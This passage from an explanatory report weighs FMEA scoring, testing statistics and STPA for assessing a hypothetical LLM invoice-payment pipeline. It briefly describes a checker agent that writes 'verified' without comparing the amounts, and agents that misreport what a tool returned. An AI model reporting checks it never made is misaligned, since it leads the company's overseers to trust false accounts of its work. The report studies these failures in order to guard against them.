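Teams that distrust the RPN often use a risk matrix instead, which combines only frequency and severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and two users can give the same risk opposite ratings. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than picking at random.

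A small invented matrix shows how this happens. A failure counts as frequent if it occurs more than 50 times a month, and as costly if each case costs more than $5,000. A failure that is neither is low risk, and one that is only frequent or only costly is medium risk.

| Cases a month | Cost per case | Total cost | Level in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $1,000 | $60,000 | Medium |
| 45 | $4,500 | $202,500 | Low |
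| 5 | $6,000 | $30,000 | Medium |

The matrix ranks the most expensive failure below the other two. It gets both comparisons wrong, whereas coin tosses would get one right on average. The most expensive failure falls just below both thresholds, while each of the others crosses one threshold and has a low value on the other scale.

The invoice failures also become rarer as they become more expensive: 40 at $2,000, 10 at $5,000 and 5 at $50,000. Multiplying severity by occurrence ranks them F1, F3, F2, the reverse of their order by expected loss. Ignoring detection explains only part of the reversal, because before any checks F2 would have cost $250,000, F1 $80,000 and F3 $50,000, so F2 should still have come first. Expensive failures are probably rarer in many payment systems, since most companies examine large payments more closely than small ones.

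### How closely people agree

Most of the evidence on human raters comes from hospitals, where teams have used FMEA for decades. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, asked a team of oncologists, physicists and radiographers to individually score 34 ways lung radiotherapy could go wrong. For 17 of the 34, the members' scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. The team then met to discuss these cases and agreed on final scores, but their agreement doesn't show that the scores are right.

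Agreement also depends on who the raters are. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025) had three medical physicists rate a cancer treatment that tracks the patient's movement. Three radiation therapists then rated two of its seven stages. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where values above 0.9 are excellent and values below 0.5 are low. Adding the therapists reduced agreement on detection from 0.95 to 0.39 at one stage and from 0.89 to 0.30 at the other, even though everyone had received the same briefing on the scale. The physicists may therefore have agreed closely more because they shared training than because they knew how often errors get through.

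Discussion did not remove this difficulty in a larger study. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 failure modes. They discussed the cases with the widest disagreement and could then choose whether to change their scores. Rewriting vague failure modes as concrete scenarios helped, but detection remained the hardest rating to agree on, partly because the centres had different equipment and procedures.

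All the detection ratings for the invoice pipeline are guesses of this kind. An accountant who has seen clerks catch wrong payments and an engineer who has seen the checker approve them could reasonably give F2 very different ratings. If both work from the engineer's diagram of the pipeline, they may give similar ratings that are both wrong.

### How well scores match recorded incidents

A harder test of the ratings is to compare them with failures that occurred before or after the analysis. Shebl and colleagues recruited two hospital teams to analyse the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, then searched three years of the hospitals' incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

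The scores did not match the reports well either. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. One team rated a failure as happening every three or four days, but it appeared in the records as rare. The teams also rated the severity of most failures at 5 to 7, but every matching report recorded no harm or minor harm. Shebl and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two sets of scores.

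This comparison is better evidence that the teams missed failure modes than that their ratings were inaccurate. Staff report only some incidents, and their reports record the harm that occurred, while an FMEA team often imagines the worst harm that could occur. With so few incidents, the lack of a significant correlation is also only weak evidence that no relation exists. But the seven reports of omitted doses show that both teams overlooked a real failure.

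Gilmore and Rowbottom found a similar gap. Of 38 incidents reported over two years, 13 matched nothing on the team's list. Nine of these were delays or problems with appointment times, which a team focused on radiation doses could easily leave out. For the invoice company, the equivalent might be a correct payment that arrives too late to earn an early-payment discount.

The choice of ranking method also changed what that hospital would have worked on first. By RPN, the top failure was coaching a patient's breathing when it wasn't necessary, which scored 400. Treating the wrong patient scored only 40 and was not in the top ten, because the team thought it was rare and easy to detect. When the researchers ranked by severity first, treating the wrong patient moved into the top four and the breathing error dropped out of the top ten.

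### Language models as raters

A company could avoid some of these arguments by having a language model assign the ratings, but models have erred in different directions in different published tests. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, models and experts scored the same 79 failures of an automated radiotherapy planning system. The experts did not look at the models' scores during their discussion.

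| Average rating | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

The models' average RPN was three times the experts'. The design exaggerated the difference somewhat, because the researchers kept the higher score whenever two models proposed the same failure. Each team member also worded the scoring request differently.

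*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) found that models rated risk lower than people did. Fifty security and IT professionals read a fictional supplier's 18 answers about its security and rated the risk of each from 0 to 10. Five models from 2025 each rated the same answers five times. The professionals' average rating was 3.60 and the models' was 1.94, but the two sets of averages rose and fell together (correlation 0.81).

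The models rated risk lower than the professionals did, but this doesn't show that they underestimate it, as Pinto and colleagues conclude, because an invented supplier has no true level of risk to compare with. The professionals also disagreed widely with one another. The standard deviation of their ratings was 2.44, larger than the gap of 1.66 between their average and the models'. Senior staff and specialists gave higher ratings than their less experienced colleagues, and the models' averages ranged from 1.50 to 2.92, so a company's answer would depend on which employee or model it picked.

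Closer agreement with experts would not solve the problem. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports that models scored severity, occurrence and detection on car systems with 70–90% accuracy, measured against answers that an expert had validated. For a car part with decades of warranty claims, an expert can base the occurrence rating on real failures. But for F3 the expert would be guessing too, so a model that matched the expert perfectly would only reproduce the guess.

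Models are more useful earlier in the process. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025), product safety professionals judged ChatGPT's work on six consumer products. They found it better at brainstorming failures and remedies than at other tasks, though some of its guidance was too generic and occasionally outlandish. A plausible but wrong rating is much harder to notice than an outlandish suggestion, which people can discard quickly.

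### The case for the discussion

Defenders of FMEA argue that its main value is making people examine a process together. Shebl and colleagues doubt the scores but still consider the method useful for mapping and understanding a process, because a researcher who followed hospital staff for two weeks recorded the same main steps as the FMEA teams.

In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026), small teams at a Finnish children's hospital analysed eight processes, most of them in two meetings. They found 59 failure modes and planned 52 corrective actions. The scores can't have mattered much to the outcome, because the teams planned a remedy for nearly everything they found. For the glass bottles used to pasteurise breast milk, a different type of bottle was meant to address four of the five failures.

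This is a good argument for holding the meetings, but it doesn't show that they reduce harm. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues acknowledge that FMEA studies usually recommend remedies and seldom report fewer failures afterwards. Their teams also agreed on each score as a group, without members first scoring individually, so the final scores don't show how much the members disagreed.

The invoice company could discover in a similar meeting that the engineer expects the clerk to catch lost instructions, while the clerk expects the checker to. That discovery doesn't depend on whether F2's detection rating is 6 or 7. The company needs a reliable ranking only if it can't fix everything, which is when an RPN is weakest.

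### Repairs to the formula

Several methods keep the three ratings but combine them differently. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) compares some of the simpler ones. The methods rank the invoice failures very differently when applied to the same nine ratings.

| Method | F1 | F2 | F3 | Order of priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the ratings (RPN) | 120 | 120 | 147 | F3, then F1 and F2 |
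| Add the ratings | 15 | 18 | 17 | F2, F3, F1 |
| Raise 3 to the power of each rating, then add | 1,053 | 59,787 | 4,401 | F2, F3, F1 |
| Severity first, then occurrence, then detection | 6, 5, 4 | 10, 2, 6 | 7, 3, 7 | F2, F3, F1 |
| Take the lowest of the three ratings | 4 | 2 | 3 | F1, F3, F2 |
| Action priority | Low | Medium | Medium | F2 and F3, then F1 |
| Expected loss from the audit | $8,000 | $150,000 | $35,000 | F2, F3, F1 |

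Adding ratings makes sense when each extra point multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed factor, such as ten, because the ratings then behave like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, includes the sum for ratings of this kind. The invoice company's detection scale doesn't work that way, so the sum's agreement with the audit is partly luck. The sum also has only 28 possible values, and as many as 75 different combinations of ratings give the same sum.

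The exponential version has 220 possible values and therefore fewer ties, but the highest rating dominates the result. Ranking by severity first has a similar drawback, because a failure with a severity of 10 always ranks above one with a 9, even if the first is rare and the second is common. Ciani and colleagues conclude that none of the alternatives removes all the faults of the RPN without introducing others.

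Franceschini and Galetto designed a method that never treats ratings as quantities. When severity, occurrence and detection are equally important, it scores each failure by the lowest of its three ratings and gives priority to the failure with the highest score. This respects the mathematics of ordinal scales, but a mathematically legitimate formula can still rank risks badly, and for the three invoice failures it exactly reverses the order of losses. The method also lets a team declare one factor more important than another. If severity has the highest importance, occurrence the middle and detection the lowest, all three failures tie, and the method's tie-breaking rule puts F3 first.

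Fuzzy scoring addresses vagueness in the ratings. A severity of 6 might count as partly "moderate" and partly "high", and a set of if-then rules turns these descriptions into a priority. With five levels for each of the three ratings, a complete set needs 125 rules. Ciani and colleagues point out that some sets have hundreds of rules, too many for an expert to realistically judge. Writing the rules also reintroduces the subjectivity the method was supposed to reduce.

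### Repairs to the ratings

Anchored scales tie each rating to a concrete description, as the invoice company's table does. *Detecting the Failures Nobody Sees*, an analysis of equipment at a healthcare training centre, recommends agreeing on the severity anchors before anyone scores, having several people rate detection independently, and reporting how far they agree. This takes little effort and makes disagreement visible. But the three radiotherapy studies all used the same published scale, and their raters still disagreed. An anchor can define a rating of 6 as missing up to 60% of errors, but choosing the right rating still requires knowing how many errors the checks miss.

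A company can also record a range instead of a single rating. If each rating may take any value in its band on the company's scale, F1's RPN lies between 64 and 216, F2's between 72 and 180, and F3's between 98 and 192. These ranges overlap so much that the failures could rank in any order, so they don't settle which failure to address first. Ranges still reflect the team's knowledge more accurately than three exact numbers, and they would show a clear priority if one range lay wholly above the others.

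Action priority uses the same three ratings but doesn't multiply them. Rangel and colleagues compared it with the usual approach in radiotherapy, which selects the failure modes with the top quarter of RPNs and any with a severity of at least 8. With the physicists' average scores, action priority selected 8 of the 63 failure modes and the usual approach selected 24. With the highest score anyone had given for each rating, action priority selected 38 and the usual approach selected 30.

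The researchers consider action priority less sensitive than the usual approach to differences between raters, and it took them less than half the time. But moving from average to worst-case scores almost quintupled the number of priorities, which suggests that it is more sensitive. The usual approach is steadier partly because it selects the top quarter of a list, which always contains about the same number of items. Action priority makes it clearer what to do next, but a company using it should check whether one rater's opinion would change the result.

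### Why no repair supplies a missing rate

All of these methods start from the ratings, so they give the same result for any two situations that a team rates the same way. Before the audit, nobody had counted how often F3 let a faulty invoice through, and the team guessed an occurrence rating of 3. The audit found 10 cases. If it had found 300, the expected loss would have been $1,050,000 instead of $35,000, but the worksheet and every sum, product, range or priority calculated from it would have been the same.

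Teams that assess established machinery can replace such guesses with failure records. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that identifying failures and their causes becomes speculative for new technologies without a failure history. Most LLM pipelines are in this position, and a team can know what triggers F2 without knowing whether to expect 5 cases a month or 50.

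The team can still use the worksheet to find out which guesses matter by marking each rating as a count, an estimate from similar cases or a guess, and then asking how wrong each guess would have to be to change the decision. At the audit's cost and catch rate, each F3 failure has an expected loss of $3,500, so F3 becomes more expensive than F2 only above about 43 cases a month. A rough count would be enough to justify starting with F2 if it were well below 43, or with F3 if it were well above.

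## Can failure and detection rates be measured instead?

The company can run as many test invoices through the pipeline as it cares to prepare, so it can replace many of the guesses on its worksheet with measurements of how often each step fails and what share of the failures its checks catch. An ordinary company can do this for failures that happen several times a month, but no realistic amount of testing is enough for failures that might happen once in ten years.

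### What a clean test can show

The company's early estimate of 60 invented amounts a month came from 12 errors in 2,000 invoices. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is about 31 to 105 a month. Testing four times as many invoices would roughly halve the width of that interval.

A test without a single failure also leaves a range. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

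*p* = 3/*n*

If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. The rule works well for more than about 30 trials.

The invoice company's audit found five lost instructions (F2) among 10,000 invoices. Suppose the company now lets the matcher read each supplier's whole email history and wants evidence that F2 is no more frequent than before. It needs 3/0.0005, or 6,000, trials without a failure. One failure would raise the upper bound to about 8 per 10,000, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. The company would then need about 9,500 trials in all, with no second failure, to lower the bound to 5 per 10,000.

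A trial counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from zero events. If the company's reviewers would notice only half of all lost instructions, the upper bound on F2 from 6,000 apparently clean trials is 10 per 10,000 instead of 5.

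The bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can assign a side effect never seen in a drug's trials a higher frequency than it really has. The same could happen to the invoice company if it ranked failures by their upper bounds. After 100 clean trials, F3 (the unverified approval) would have a bound of 3%, five times the measured rate of F1, only because the company had tested F3 less.

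*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can be counterproductive in later calculations, and says it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the pessimism also compounds when an analyst combines several bounds. This matters for any calculation that spans several steps. The company should therefore record the number of trials and failures beside every bound.

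### Testing where the trigger is present

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 monthly invoices come from suppliers with long email histories, and the company believes F2 arises only there. It can then test those invoices alone. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on F2's rate among them is 1%, or 5 of the 500 each month. The company reaches the same monthly bound as before with a twentieth of the trials.

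The saving depends entirely on the belief about the trigger. Experiments show that models overlook more when their input is long, but they don't show that short histories are safe. If the matcher also loses an instruction on 0.2% of the other 9,500 invoices, the company will have 19 more failures a month, and the 300 trials won't detect them. Testing the belief to the same standard would take 5,700 clean trials on the other invoices, which would cancel the whole saving.

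Testing can also be restricted to invoices that come with an instruction, which requires no theory about what triggers F2. F2 can happen only when there is an instruction to lose, and about 50 invoices a month have one. Thirty trials without a failure on a fair sample of those invoices would put an upper bound of about 10% on their failure rate, which is again 5 a month. The sample is hard to find because someone has to identify the instructions without using the matcher, and a search for words such as "hold" or "dispute" will miss the oddly phrased emails that the matcher may also be most likely to miss.

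### How many alerts are real?

The audit found that the company's checks caught 90% of the 40 invented amounts (F1), but that figure doesn't account for false alarms. A detector could catch the same share and also flag 5% of correct invoices.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented amount | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Correct amount | 498 | 9,462 | 9,960 |
| Total | 534 | 9,466 | 10,000 |

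Only 36 of the 534 alerts, or 7%, are real errors. The detector may still be worth having, because at five minutes an alert, a clerk would spend about 45 hours a month checking them and prevent $72,000 in losses, at the audit's figure of $2,000 per missed error. But the clerk would see about 14 false alarms for every real error and might soon start dismissing alerts without a proper look, in which case the share of errors actually caught would be well below 90%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would leave 136 alerts, more than a quarter of them real.

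The 90% catch rate is estimated from a small number of errors. If the company plants 40 wrong amounts and the detector catches 36, the true catch rate could be from about 76% to 97%, so the detector might miss between one and nine invented amounts a month.

Checking a random sample of approved invoices would hardly help, because with 4 errors among 9,466 invoices, a sample of 500 would contain an error only about one time in five. Planting errors is far more efficient, provided they are as hard to spot as the reader's own errors. If a clerk plants an error by changing $1,200 to $9,999, it is much easier to spot.

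### How well do current detectors work?

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. It used language models to insert hallucinations into factual texts and records of agents at work, because natural hallucinations are infrequent and expensive to label. In some of the altered records, the agent calls the right tool and then misreports what it returned, which resembles F1. Fourteen models had to judge whether each sample contained a hallucination.

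On factual text, the best model was about 84% accurate, and most others scored between 50% and 70%. On the agent records, the best scores were 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always gave it would have scored 50%. Newer models may do better.

Half of the test samples contained a hallucination, compared with 0.4% of the company's invoices. If a detector were right 72% of the time on both kinds of invoice, it would catch 29 of the 40 invented amounts and raise almost 2,800 false alarms. The company needs to know both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, and an accuracy figure from a balanced test doesn't separate them. Qiu and colleagues also found that training a model on examples of hallucinations taught it to recognise particular patterns but didn't consistently improve its performance on other kinds of data.

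A competition on Arabic question answering produced similarly modest results. According to *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), when given one hallucinated answer and one correct answer, the best systems picked out the hallucination about 77% of the time, both on new questions and on answers from unseen models.

Detector scores from different tests are seldom comparable. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. In one of their examples, the same prediction scored anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether annotators had marked the error by character, word, entity or sentence. Published scores can help the invoice company decide which detectors to try, but the company will need to test them on its own invoices to find out how well they work.

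Researchers also use language models as judges, and the invoice pipeline uses one as its checker. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing a judge with human annotators on a representative sample, and repeating the comparison whenever the task, the arrangement of agents or any model changes.

Such a comparison has to include the answers that the judge accepted. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers that their judge had marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. This is good evidence that the judge rarely rejected correct answers, but the review didn't measure how many wrong answers the judge accepted, which is the mistake that costs the invoice company money. An audit of the invoices that the checker referred to a person would likewise miss the errors in invoices that it approved.

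An agent's confidence in its own work is also an uncertain guide to whether it succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, then checked the ratings for calibration (tasks rated 80% succeed about 80% of the time) and discrimination (successful tasks get higher ratings than failed ones). Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the simulated airline desk, but not on a set of general assistant tasks, where it was worse in some of the newest models.

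To decide which payments to review, a company needs discrimination, meaning confidence scores that tend to be lower for wrong approvals than for correct ones. If 1% of the checker's approvals are wrong and it reports 99% confidence in every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the wrong ones. The wording of an answer may not help much either. Among the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 7%, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%.

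### Right once and right every time

The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average chance of getting all sixteen answers in a family right was 85.8%. Much of the drop occurs because sixteen successes are less likely than one. Requiring all sixteen also widens small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on all sixteen.

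The invoice company runs each invoice once, so the expected number of wrong payments depends on the single-try rate. The model's consistency between runs determines how much the company can learn from repeating the same test. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent from one run to the next, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give it about a 91.5% chance of answering a question correctly on all four tries. It actually answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four tries and only 97.9% correctly on at least one, so when it failed a question, it nearly always failed again.

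With a reader like that, running 600 invoices ten times each gives little more evidence than running each once. The company might think it had 6,000 clean trials and a bound of 5 per 10,000, when the bound was closer to 50. Switching models doesn't guarantee independent trials either. On one spatial question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three variants together produced 11.

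Other agents vary much more between runs. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) had agents diagnose the causes of computer outages. With the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, the agent found the cause in at least one run for 89% of the outages, in most runs for 74%, and in every run for only 51%. The company would learn a lot from repeating cases with an agent like this. It should therefore run a small sample of invoices several times first, and use the results to decide whether to spend the rest of its budget on repeats or on new invoices.

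Reliability has not improved as much as accuracy. Across 24 months of model releases up to mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved moderately on the airline desk and hardly at all on the general assistant tasks. Most agents coped well when tools timed out or returned errors, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. Tidying the wording of the matcher's prompt may therefore change how often the matcher fails.

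### When a measured rate stops applying

A failure rate applies only to a particular system in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a test predicts failures in service only if its cases are statistically representative of real use, and that nobody can convert a rate from one environment into a rate for another. If the company tests its reader on last year's invoices and then buys a subsidiary with German suppliers, it has no measured rate for the German invoices.

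The error rate can change greatly with a new model version or a different setting. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the single-try error rate fell from 14.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 6.6% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 20.7% of answers wrong at its lowest reasoning effort and 8.3% at its highest. After either change, a company still using the old figure would have overestimated the error rate by a factor of two or more.

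Repairs are a harder problem because they can introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be a long period of operation without a failure. If the invoice company changes a prompt or a model every month, no version handles more than 10,000 invoices. Even if a version never fails, that record can't show that the rate of any type of failure is below 3 per 10,000.

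Testing and repairing also bring diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults appear first. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures grew 3.7-fold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

For very rare failures, the amount of testing becomes absurd. If an observer starts with no prior knowledge and the failure rate is constant, the chance of surviving a further time *t* after a failure-free period *t₀* is

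*t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*)

A system that has run without failure has an even chance of running for as long again without failure. After 6,000 clean invoices, the odds that the company's next 6,000 will be clean are roughly even. If the company wants 95% confidence that a ruinous payment happens less than once in 10 million invoices, it needs 30 million clean trials, or 250 years of invoices.

An observer with strong prior beliefs needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants a median of a million hours before the first failure, but will test for only a thousand hours, essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before testing starts. Engineers can base such a belief about a bridge or an engine on a well-understood theory and a long record of similar designs, but the invoice company has neither.

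Computers can now simulate far more tests than they could in 1993. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that the doubt then moves to the software that runs the tests and the record of correct answers. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the airline desk's 50 tasks, for example, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents looked much better calibrated on those, because a faulty answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. If one in a thousand of the company's reference records is wrong, extra trials can't establish a failure rate much below one in a thousand unless someone investigates every mismatch.

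Littlewood and Strigini say that what a company can show depends on the system, the evidence it can collect and the confidence it wants. There is no single failure rate below which testing becomes useless, and they reject the numerical limits that later writers attributed to them.

### What the test has to resemble

Sample size does not affect whether the company is testing the right thing. Reid and colleagues use five types of validity to examine that question.

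| Type of validity | What it requires | How an invoice test could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers all the relevant cases | It contains no credit notes or handwritten invoices |
| Criterion | Scores agree with a trusted standard or real outcomes | Versions that score better in the test don't make fewer wrong payments |
| Construct | The test measures the intended quality | It counts how often the checker writes "verified", not how often it compares the amounts |
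| External | Results carry over to other settings | The test emails are short and tidy, unlike the company's mailbox |
| Consequential | Someone has considered what happens if the results mislead | Managers use a good score to remove the clerk's daily review |

A larger sample doesn't fix any of these faults. The construct example is especially relevant to F3, because a checker that accepts the matcher's note without making the comparison could still write "verified" every time.

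Since tests before launch can't settle external validity, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages that gradually increase exposure to harm. For the invoice pipeline, they might look like this:

1. **Simulation:** the company gives the agents invented invoices designed to provoke F1, F2 and F3.
2. **Sandbox:** it replays last year's invoices with the bank's payment tool disconnected.
3. **Pilot:** the pipeline pays real invoices from a few suppliers, below a set amount and with a person approving each payment.
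4. **Full deployment:** it handles all invoices, and the company monitors it for known failures and gives staff a way to report new ones.

The later stages are more realistic but may supply fewer trials. A replay of 6,000 invoices with no failures bounds the failure rate at 5 per 10,000, while a clean pilot of 500 bounds it only at 60 per 10,000. The pilot can't replace the replay's statistics, but it can show whether the replay was misleading. If the rate of invented amounts was 0.4% in the replay but is 2% in the pilot, the company should find out why before it goes further. Reid and colleagues also note that closer supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems. A person who approves every payment will catch some F3 failures that would get through later, so the company should record what the pipeline would have paid without that person.

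Testing ordinary cases is an inefficient way to find rare failures at any stage. To find them, Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing problems, such as contradictory instructions, a missing fact or a malfunctioning agent. These tests can show that a failure is possible and what happens next, but they do not by themselves give a monthly failure rate, and the same is true of any test built from difficult cases.

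### What justifies the size of a safety factor?

A company that expects real use to be harsher than its tests can multiply the measured rate by a safety factor. Reid and colleagues propose estimating the rate in service as *p* × *n*, where *p* is the rate in simulation and *n* is the factor. They recommend a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained setting and a larger one for a complex setting. If F1 affects 0.4% of invoices in the sandbox, a factor of 3 gives an estimate of 1.2%, or 120 invoices a month.

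When a test has no failures, *p* is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. The company should multiply the upper bound instead. The 300 clean trials on long histories gave an upper bound of 5 lost instructions a month, and a factor of 3 raises it to 15. This doesn't work for a failure mode that is missing from the list, because there is no rate to multiply.

It is harder to justify setting the factor at 3 rather than 30. Engineers can build a physical structure to withstand more stress than it will meet and expect it to be dependable under ordinary stress. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning requires an identifiable stress and a system that responds to it continuously, and that software normally lacks both. Language models show a similar lack of continuity. In most of the four-question families where one of the twelve best models in *Humanity's First Exam*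 failed, it failed only one question and got the other three right on every try. No known measure of stress separates the failed question from the other three.

Reid and colleagues tie the size of the factor to confidence in the simulation but give no method for quantifying that confidence. The factor is therefore another subjective score, though it is more transparent than a detection rating because anyone can see how it changes the result.

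A company can give its factor some support by keeping a record of whether it holds. Suppose it fixes the factor at 5 in advance, and in three successive releases the rate in service is less than five times the rate in the sandbox. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, starting from ignorance, a method that has worked *n* times out of *n* has an expected chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of working next time, which here is 4/5. They consider the formula's assumptions probably optimistic, because the next case is assumed to be similar to the earlier ones. A release that replaces the model behind all four agents may not be similar.

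Sometimes the company can decide without settling on a factor. F1 costs $8,000 a month by the audit's figures. If the company would tolerate $40,000, its decision stays the same for any factor up to 5. F2 costs $150,000, so if the company would tolerate $200,000, a factor of 1.4 would change its decision.

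## Can a pipeline be unsafe when every component works as designed?

A system can cause an accident even when each of its components works as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the landing legs detected contact with the ground. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was normal for the sensors, but the software's requirements did not account for it. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

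An FMEA worksheet starts from the ways each component can fail, so it has no obvious row for such an accident. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works back to the commands that could cause it. In the invoice pipeline, STPA finds a wrong payment that is missing from the company's worksheet.

### Accidents as a problem of control

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (system-theoretic accident model and processes). In STAMP, an accident happens when nothing enforces a limit the system must stay within, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft. A broken part can cause this, but so can a missing requirement, a late message or two people who each assume the other is in charge. Older methods instead treat an accident as a chain of failures, which engineers can break by making parts more reliable or adding barriers.

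The model describes a system as a set of control loops. A controller is a person, program or agent that gives commands, called control actions, to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller's decisions depend on its process model, the information it holds about the state of the process. The lander's process model was wrong because it recorded a landing that had not happened. For an LLM agent, the process model is mostly what the software has put in the context window.

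Leveson argues that engineers can analyse components separately only if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and are not part of feedback loops. The checker in the invoice pipeline breaks the second condition whenever the matcher's note leads it to skip a comparison it would make when run alone (F3).

Leveson also objects to assigning failure probabilities to software, because software does not fail at random. Language models are a partial exception, since their output is partly random and the company can measure how often F1 (the invented amount) occurs. The objection still applies to flaws in the pipeline's design, which produce the same result in the same circumstances.

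### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The first step of STPA is to name the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is any harm that stakeholders find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case external conditions. For example, having sent a supplier money the company meant to withhold is a hazard. The company can control whether that happens, even though it cannot control whether the supplier goes bankrupt.

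The invoice company chooses two losses, money it cannot recover and deliveries from suppliers who stop trading with it. It then writes down two hazards:

- **Improper payment:** the company pays money that it does not owe or is disputing.
- **Missed payment:** the company does not pay what it owes by the due date.

Neither hazard names a component, so the analysis does not assume where the fault will lie. Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the company must not send a payment while a hold on it is in force", where a hold is an instruction to withhold payment.

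The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command what and what information comes back. In words, the company's diagram looks like this:

| Controller | Control actions | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Sets the amount above which a person must approve | Monthly totals |
| Purchasing staff | Place a hold by email; release a hold | Reports of damaged goods |
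| Checker | Approves an invoice; refers it to a person | The reader's record and the matcher's note |
| Payer | Sends payment | The approval, the due date and the bank's confirmation |
| Clerk | Approves a referred invoice; cancels a payment | Referred invoices and the daily list of payments |

The reader and the matcher supply information but issue no commands, so the diagram shows them only as sources for the checker. Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the structure can expose flaws before any further analysis. Here, the purchasing staff can place a hold but never learn whether it stopped the payment. The payer receives no information about holds and relies on an approval that may be weeks old.

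### Four ways to send a payment unsafely

In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and looks for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four types of unsafe control action. For "send payment", they give the following results:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The payer sends nothing for a valid invoice that is due | Missed payment |
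| Given when it should not be | The payer sends money while a hold is in force, pays the same invoice twice, or sends the wrong amount | Improper payment |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The payer sends money after the due date, or pays in full before the company has processed a credit note that reduces the bill | Either |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | None for a single payment | None |

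The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, so it does not apply to a single bank transfer. If the company also let the payer run standing monthly payments, those payments could continue after the contract had ended.

Each entry has to state the circumstances that make the action unsafe, because sending payments is the pipeline's job. The analyst records the actual circumstances, such as a hold being in force, and leaves the reasons for the mistake to the next step. The analyst also includes actions that an existing safeguard would probably stop, because STPA requires considering the worst case, in which the clerk does not recognise the supplier's name on the list.

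### A hold that arrives too late

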